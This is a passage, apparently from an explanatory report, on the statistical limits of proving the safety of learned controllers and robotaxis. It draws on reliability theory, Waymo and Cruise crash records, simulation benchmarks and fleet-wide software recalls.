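| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Even these figures assume independent trials, and tests of a learned controller often aren't independent. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a landing in the same simulated gust adds no evidence. If the drone's 3,000 landings used only 30 gust patterns, and the gust determines the outcome, the tester has run 30 trials and can claim only a failure rate below about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models the chance of a failure as depending on whether the previous run failed, and finds that small departures from independence significantly change what a tester can claim.

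### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Two papers from 1993 established that testing could not show that ordinary software meets the strictest limits, and their reasoning also applies to networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years to produce one. Butler and Finelli then examined several possible shortcuts.

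One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one reanalysed experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, with each repair cutting the rate to about a quarter on average. If this trend continued, a controller that runs ten times a second would meet the target after 23 repairs. But later faults cause failures less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

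Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a network. It depends on each repair removing one fault and changing nothing else, but retraining can alter behaviour almost everywhere, as it did in Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control experiment.

Faster testing doesn't help enough either. For a slow system that receives one input a minute, Butler and Finelli found that tests running at 1,000 times normal speed would still take 42 years to find the last fault that had to be removed.

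The remaining shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would claim the system was over 300 times more reliable than it is. When researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on similar data would presumably share at least as many weaknesses.

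### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. Take an observer with no opinion, for whom every failure rate λ is equally plausible before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived the test. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over all these rates gives

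P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of completing one more ten-hour flight is 99%, but its chance of lasting another billion hours is one in a million. An observer would have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation before the chance of another billion reached one half.

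An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must essentially believe this before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked what could justify such a belief.

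A good development process is one possible source of further evidence. If a company's method has produced n very reliable systems in n attempts, and an observer had no prior opinion of the method, the probability that the next system will be equally reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or 92%. This is encouraging but far below the confidence needed for an airliner, and it assumes that someone has shown that all ten earlier systems were that reliable. Mathematical proof can also help, but a proof may contain mistakes, and it holds only for a model of the system. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence would help somewhat but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

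They advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely so heavily on the software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety software. By the rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support that figure, and it is feasible to test a shutdown system that many times in a realistic simulator. Separate safeguards have to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

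### Why a fleet of cars can get further

The best-known version of this calculation for cars is from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that automated cars kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years.

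A large commercial fleet would need far less time. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure, so the cars have a much easier target. Experience also builds up quickly because the records of identical copies can be added together. If the 8,000 or so robotaxis in service in 2025 all ran one version of the software for 12 hours a day, they would cover 275 million miles in four months. The same fleet would need about 86 years to drive 3 billion hours.

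However, a clean record is a harsh test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times safer than they are. A merely good car will probably have deaths on its record, and the comparison then takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of proving a 20% improvement, if the cars really are 20% better:

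| Outcome | Failure-free miles to match human drivers | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 8,000 robotaxis could settle the question for reported crashes in about a month and for injuries in about ten weeks, but they would need 13 years for deaths. All this evidence arrives after the cars are on public roads, so it can justify expanding or withdrawing a service, but somebody has to approve the first few thousand cars on other grounds. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

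### Starting from earlier evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a car from its design, simulations and proofs before it drives on public roads. Ordinary Bayesian methods require this knowledge to be expressed as a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that distribution.

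Conservative Bayesian inference replaces the complete curve with one or two statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this figure". The method then uses whichever curve consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND figures. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to become 95% confident that it is no worse than they are. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because a flaw that small takes the most driving to detect.

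The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. The required distance is

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

Over this distance, the very safe car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the slightly unsafe one a 47% chance, so a clean record favours the very safe car by about 2.1:1. Starting with 90% confidence that the car is very safe reduces the required driving by three-quarters compared with the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the required distance is 476 million miles, more than the RAND figure, because the odds that the car is very safe must rise from 1:9 to 19:1.

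A single death removes the advantage of starting out confident. Suppose the assessor who started with 90% confidence wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. This would take about 190 million miles without any deaths. With one death it takes 3.9 billion, while an assessor who started with no opinion would need only 1.15 billion. A nearly perfect car would be very unlikely to kill anyone so soon, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that made the short test sufficient.

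The method therefore depends on the source of the 90%. Driving records of earlier versions could hardly supply it, since showing that even one version is 100 times safer than people would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Such subsystems are a reasonable source, but a monitor that misses the same hazards as the main controller would not justify that confidence.

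Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the approach to predicting future operation. Their formula shows how much a prior belief changes the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini found. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the software practically never fails, the worst-case chance that it will run for as long again without failing is 97%. With 50% confidence, the chance is 83%, and with 10% confidence it is 48%, close to the figure for an observer with no opinion. These percentages do not depend on the length of the test.

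Failure counts also have to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and many logs record only that it failed. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Sorting the failures afterwards is difficult because, once the monitor has braked, an analyst can't observe what would have happened otherwise and has to reconstruct it, usually by simulation.

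Evidence from similar conditions can also count in part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a car has completed 1,000 winter scenarios without failure and an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving in the same city is no more dangerous. The winter scenarios replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones.

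### Making danger common in a simulator

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so a simulator that copies ordinary traffic wastes nearly all its time. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for the change. If x is everything that happens in a run, P(x) its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimate from n runs is

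crash rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a crash

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Each crash after such a cut-in then counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 runs produce 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or two crashes per million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about half a million trips to produce one crash.

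The difficulty is deciding which vehicles should misbehave, when and how. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide this. Standard reinforcement learning failed because almost every moment of driving is harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from such moments. The researchers therefore removed the harmless moments, which made up 99.3% of all time steps in one experiment, from the training data.

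In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all the experiments, the speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times. The altered traffic caused crashes in 0.32% of runs, compared with about one run in 6 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After reweighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on test tracks. Shuo Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that he expected the approach to work for medical robots and aerospace systems too.

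A speed-up of 100,000 would reduce 3 billion hours to 30,000, which a computer cluster could easily simulate. But the estimate would be only as accurate as P(x), the assumed frequencies of events in the real world. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as assumed, the true crash rate after cut-ins is five times the estimate, however many runs there are. The estimate also omits crashes caused by events the simulator never includes, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. In Feng and colleagues' study, the altered events were manoeuvres by other vehicles, so the speed-up doesn't extend to a camera network's errors in low sun.

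The driving intelligence test in the Mcity licensing proposal relies on accelerated simulation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan et al., 2025) applied both parts of the proposal to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware failed at least six of the 14 scenarios in the licensing test, where a single collision fails a scenario. The driving intelligence test put its crash rate at three per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, and revealed faults nobody had been looking for, including unexpected stops at roundabouts. This shows that the test can reject a poor driver. But a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would also have revealed a crash rate that high, so the result is little evidence of how well the test would measure a car as safe as a human driver.

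Researchers are now trying to make simulated crashes more realistic. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), existing simulations distort how people behave, how vehicles move and how often situations arise. Its simulator, CrashSim, finds records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the other road users. This should make the crashes more realistic, but records of human crashes can't show which situations are dangerous only for a machine.

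### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so engineers can measure a fleet's near-miss rate much sooner. They often identify near misses by the time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 10 metres from another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of one second.

Suppose human drivers have one crash for every 200 near misses, and an automated fleet has 100 near misses in a million miles. If the same ratio applies, the fleet will crash about once every 2 million miles, even though it has not crashed yet. Those 100 near misses are enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within about 20%. Estimating the crash rate that precisely from crashes alone would take about 100 crashes, or 200 million miles of driving. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) supports this reasoning with a mathematical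 analysis in which near misses reduce the uncertainty of crash estimates without any extra crash data. The paper also warns that a model can perform well on substitute measures and still miss the rarest and most extreme cases.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes is hard to establish. The American driving study that Olleja and colleagues used contained 682 near-crashes and three crashes among its sudden cut-ins, or about 227 to one. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 80 to one to 1,100 to one.

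A machine's ratio of near misses to crashes may also differ from a person's. In most human near misses, the driver notices the danger late but brakes hard enough to avoid a crash. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, so it may produce very few near misses before it kills someone. Another system that routinely leaves small gaps but reacts instantly might have many near misses and few crashes. Applying the human ratio would understate the first system's danger and overstate the second's.

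Near misses may be more useful for checking a simulator. If the simulator predicts 100 per million miles and the fleet records 300, engineers can learn that it is wrong before anyone is hurt. Feng and colleagues compared the distances and times to collision in their accelerated traffic with those in ordinary simulated traffic. Comparing them with data from real roads would also test the assumed frequencies.

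Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over, are a poorer substitute. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for safety claims. A company can reduce the count without making the software safer, by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### What a human licence relied on

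By the same arithmetic, a driving test shows almost nothing about a learner's crash rate. A learner who drives ten miles without a crash has shown only that they crash less than about 30 times per 100 miles. American drivers have 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so that upper bound is about 160,000 times the ordinary rate. A pilot with 1,500 accident-free hours has shown only an accident rate below one per 500 hours, and a rate near that limit would be disastrous for an airline.

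These licences work because the examiner knows the population the candidate comes from. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and their crash and death rates are public. The examiner only has to check that the candidate is a fairly typical member of this population who can see, steer and follow the rules. Littlewood and Strigini described the same reasoning for engineered products and identified two ways it can go wrong. The record may cover too small a sample of the population, or the new product may not belong to it. For human drivers, the sample is enormous and a new driver clearly belongs to the population.

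For pilots and reactor operators, the authorities could also rely on regular checks, and on colleagues and automatic safeguards that catch mistakes.

There is no comparable population for a new network. Earlier versions from the same company are the closest equivalent, but they are few and their failure rates are uncertain. The examination therefore has to supply much more of the evidence, which is realistic when the target is moderate. If surgeons make a certain mistake in one operation in 200, a run of 600 trials without that mistake, under the same conditions, could show that a robot does no worse. Similarly, 150 attempts without a failure would be enough for the valve that a hurried crew fails to close one time in 50, if the plant's other safeguards stay in place.

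## Whether a good record predicts behaviour in new conditions

By 2026, one system with learned components, Waymo's, had driven far enough on public roads for researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in 2020. Its record is good, but it comes from one company in a few cities. An authority in another city, or one assessing another developer's application, has to decide how much it can infer from that record.

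### Waymo's crash record

The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It uses the crash reports that companies operating automated cars must send to NHTSA. Until 2025, they had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. By contrast, about half of all human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

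In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore filtered the reports for July 2021 to December 2024 so that they resembled crashes reported to the police.

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
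| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo cars without a human driver | 64 |

The three researchers used their judgement to get from 736 to 159. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They kept the doubtful cases, which make up 39 of the final 64, so they probably overstated Waymo's crash rate. They excluded 308 other incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. For Waymo's rate to match the human one, about 139 of these would have to be reportable, which is hard to believe.

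Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in this period, so 64 crashes gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The results varied by city:

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
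|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two crashes. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Even in San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes, the reduction could have been anywhere from 4% to 58%. Waymo's miles were split among the cities differently from the human miles, but this hardly affects the total. If its cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

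Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and adds Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. By then, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes. The apparent problem in Austin was probably due to chance, or else Waymo had solved it.

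The two comparisons are not independent. Both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that Waymo wrote, and most of the 50 million miles in the earlier study also appear in the later total. But the law requires Waymo to file those reports, and the IIHS researchers decided for themselves what to count. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's result.

### Choosing the human drivers

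A self-driving car's advantage depends on which human drivers researchers compare it with, and this choice matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's estimate is 6.71, more than five times as high.

Part of the difference comes from a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. In Phoenix, this correction accounts for the whole gap between the two human rates. In San Francisco, most of the gap probably comes from location. The IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used county data and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.

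Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below its own benchmark. The IIHS benchmark, with the same correction for unreported crashes, would be about 1.87, and Waymo's rate is 64% below that. Waymo's benchmark is better in principle because it adjusts for the city-centre traffic its taxis drive in, but an adjustment this large needs independent checking. The cars have fewer injury crashes than either benchmark, but how much safer they appear depends heavily on which one an authority uses.

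Both studies leave out freeways. Driverless Waymo cars did not use them during the IIHS study period, and in 2026 Waymo still had too few freeway miles for a comparison. Neither study could compare driving at the same times of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo, so part of the reduction in injuries may come from having fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injuries.

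There is much less evidence about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo considers even its larger mileage too small to compare deaths separately.

The human averages also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so beating those averages does not show that a car matches a competent and careful driver. The invented example used earlier to explain that standard assumed that careful drivers crash half as often as the average. If that were true of real drivers, Waymo's overall reduction of 68% would meet the standard, but its 35% reduction in San Francisco would not.

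### What examiners take for granted about people

A good record is evidence of how a driver behaves in the conditions where the driver earned it. People's records seem to predict their behaviour in new conditions well because examiners already know so much about people, which is also why a short driving test works for them.

Koopman objects to driving tests for machines because, he argues, the test is only half of what a driving licence requires, and the other half is age. A 12-year-old who handles a car perfectly still can't have a licence, because a driver also needs the maturity to notice that something is wrong, avoid danger and improvise. The examiner can leave most of this out of a short test because a candidate aged 16 or over has had years of ordinary life in which to learn it. For a machine, Koopman suggests that the closest equivalent to maturity is a rigorous engineering process.

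A record of 271 million miles is much stronger evidence than a road test. Waymo argues that over that distance its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights, and that its crash rate would be higher if the cars couldn't handle them. This argument is convincing for hazards common enough to affect the crash rate, but not for hazards that the cars have met only a few times or that rarely end in a crash.

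### A pedestrian under the car

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is the best-known case of a machine failing in a way that an attentive person would not. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

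The Cruise car had begun tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. Nearly 5 seconds before the impact, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. After the other car struck her, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking then would have prevented the impact, but the car sped up slightly. It hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped.

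The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. It dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, until wheel slip caused by her legs triggered another stop. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time. She survived with severe injuries.

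Cruise's own technical investigation found that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened. It found no hardware or software fault, so the crash is an example of what the road standard ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for remote staff to confirm it could move.

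This case closely fits Koopman's objection. Few drivers have ever had a person under their car, but they don't need practice to know that someone they have just hit must still be nearby. No plausible number of uneventful miles would have revealed that the Cruise car had no equivalent of this knowledge. One crash can't show how common such gaps are, and this one was simple to fix once engineers knew about it. But an authority has to make its decision while there may be gaps nobody has found yet.

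### Small changes to a familiar road

Real crashes differ in many ways at once, so they are a poor test of how much one unfamiliar feature matters. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates such features with 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, but one contains a situation from the standard simulator and the other a variation on it. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car might stand at an unusual angle.

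They tested seven learned drivers, whose success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. These are the results for the four that drove reliably on the familiar ones, with a conventional rule-based driver for comparison:

| Driver | Successful on familiar routes | Successful on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
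| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Of the learned drivers, PlanT 2.0 had the best record on familiar routes, but its performance dropped the most on changed ones. It failed on 15% of familiar routes and 42% of changed routes, where TransFuser++ performed better. An authority that chose among these drivers by their records on familiar routes would have picked the wrong one for the new conditions.

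The simulator gives PlanT the exact positions of the objects around it, so its failures can't be due to poor perception. It did very badly when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road and it should have stopped and waited. TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle in its way and drove into it at full speed. In the most extreme test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. All four controllers scored zero on this test after near-perfect scores on the matching familiar routes, even though TransFuser++ has a laser scanner that can detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

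Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned patterns specific to the simulator. If cones in the training data usually come before a lane change, a network can learn to change lanes whenever it detects a cone, which fails when the cone is in the next lane. A person would also make mistakes on unusual roads, but would not normally have to relearn what an obstacle is when the obstacle is a hay bale.

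The comparison with the rule-based driver is less informative than it looks because the researchers had extended that driver's rules to cover the new situations, and it also receives exact positions. Its high score mainly shows that the changed routes were passable. The learned drivers are research systems, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads, so the 22.8% drop is not an estimate of what would happen to a commercial fleet in a new city.

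Other research suggests that new scenes don't always make performance much worse. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that some pretrained driving networks did about as well in unfamiliar scenes as in familiar ones, while two other learned drivers did much worse. The findings are compatible if a new street often contains the same kinds of situation as an old one. A good record probably predicts behaviour well in new places that present familiar problems, but much less well when the problem is unfamiliar, even on a familiar street.

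### One mistake across a fleet

In autumn 2025, a weakness in Waymo's shared software led its cars to make the same mistake around school buses. American drivers normally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus, but then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove past it while its signals were still on. Human drivers who pass a stopped school bus are usually impatient or inattentive, and would rarely do it to get out of the bus's way.

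The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. It replaced the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and later declared a recall. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. No collision occurred, so comparing crash rates for those weeks would not have revealed the fault, however many miles the comparison covered.

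The Austin school district reported five more school-bus incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, although the company said its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents took place after the remedy was supposed to be complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The Austin district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo responds that it has not received a school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

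At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, so the violations should not all count as repetitions of one software fault. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, describes the incident.

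Freeway roadworks are a clearer case of cars failing together. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's published advantage over human drivers excludes freeway driving, so it provided no evidence about this risk.

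Shared mistakes also make a clean record less informative. Suppose an unusual road layout triggers a fault on one day in 500, and 20 cars crash each time, an average of one crash every 25 days. If crashes happened independently, the fleet would expect about ten in its first 250 days, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000. Because the crashes come in groups of 20, the chance of none is 61%. To find such faults, the authority needs evidence from many different days and layouts, since adding more cars on the same streets on the same days helps much less.

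### People also fail together

Defenders of fleet records can reply that human drivers' failures have common causes too. Alcohol affects thousands of drivers on the same Saturday night, and fatigue affects many on the same holiday weekend. People also copy each other. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five human drivers passed the same school bus, including one who had been behind the Waymo.

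Human crash rates in one city do not perfectly predict those in another either. In Waymo's data, the human rate of injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, a factor of 3.4. Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, a factor of 1.7. Some of the human variation comes from Waymo's adjustments to the human figures. Even so, Waymo's average rate in four of the cities would have predicted its rate in the fifth fairly well.

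The reply shows that shared failure is no reason to hold machines to an impossible standard. But drunk and tired driving happens every week, so its effects are already in the human crash rate and will probably continue at about the same level. A software fault that has not yet been triggered does not affect a fleet's record. If human drivers and a software-driven fleet had equal crash rates this year, the human rate would therefore still be the more reliable prediction for next year.

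A company can also correct its whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Some people still drive into flooded roads despite years of safety campaigns. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed but did not stop. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Waymo restricted its whole fleet that same day, keeping the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

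This advantage is real, but some types of correction take longer than others. Within a day, Waymo could stop its cars from using certain roads, but teaching them to behave correctly on those roads took longer and did not always work the first time. When it recalled the cars over the floods, it was still developing a final remedy. After the April incidents at the Phoenix roadworks, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures, but the seven cars in California entered a different kind of closure a month later. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the fleet in June. For school buses, Waymo finished the software update eight weeks after the first known incident, and a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the update was adequate.

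An authority should therefore give a company credit for finding its own mistakes and restricting its cars quickly. It should give much less credit for announcing a software fix until the cars have encountered the same hazard many more times.

### The same cars in a new city

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities that Waymo enters later. For ordinary traffic, this caution now looks somewhat too strong. Waymo's later figures for Austin and Atlanta show injury rates 84% and 87% below its human benchmarks. Atlanta's result comes from only about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but even at the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range, the reduction there would be about 74%. If another city has similar streets, weather and traffic laws, an authority can reasonably expect Waymo's cars to have fewer injury crashes than the city's human drivers.

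The record that has transferred so far, though, is that of Waymo's whole operation, not of its software alone. Waymo chose these cities, decided when its cars were ready to drive there without a human driver, and limited where they could go. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the same software would perform in a city that Waymo had judged too difficult.

The authority must next list the conditions in the new city that the old ones lack. Snow is the obvious example, since none of the cities in Waymo's data has much of it. Suppose human drivers in a new city have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the average benchmark in Waymo's data. Suppose also that 5% of the fleet's driving there is in snow, and that it keeps its present rate of 0.67 in the other 95%. The fleet could then have 62 injury crashes per million miles in snow, more than 90 times its usual rate, and still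 have a slightly lower overall rate than human drivers. As with the cargo drone in crosswinds, the authority therefore needs a separate result for snow, and can exclude snow from the permission until it has one.

Crash rates are also the wrong evidence for rare hazards and for violations that seldom end in a crash. Testers have to stage these situations deliberately, using a school bus, a flooded lane and a row of cones. Sivak and Schoettle named flooded roads in 2015 as something a driving test might have to cover. In 2026, after hundreds of millions of miles of driving, Waymo had to recall its cars because of a flooded road. The software had detected the water, so the car would have passed a test of recognition alone.

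After the service starts, the authority should count violations and near misses as well as crashes. The school bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing vehicles, and such footage helped investigators establish what the car had done. In a city where school buses don't have these cameras, a similar fault could go unnoticed outside the company for longer.

### A new developer

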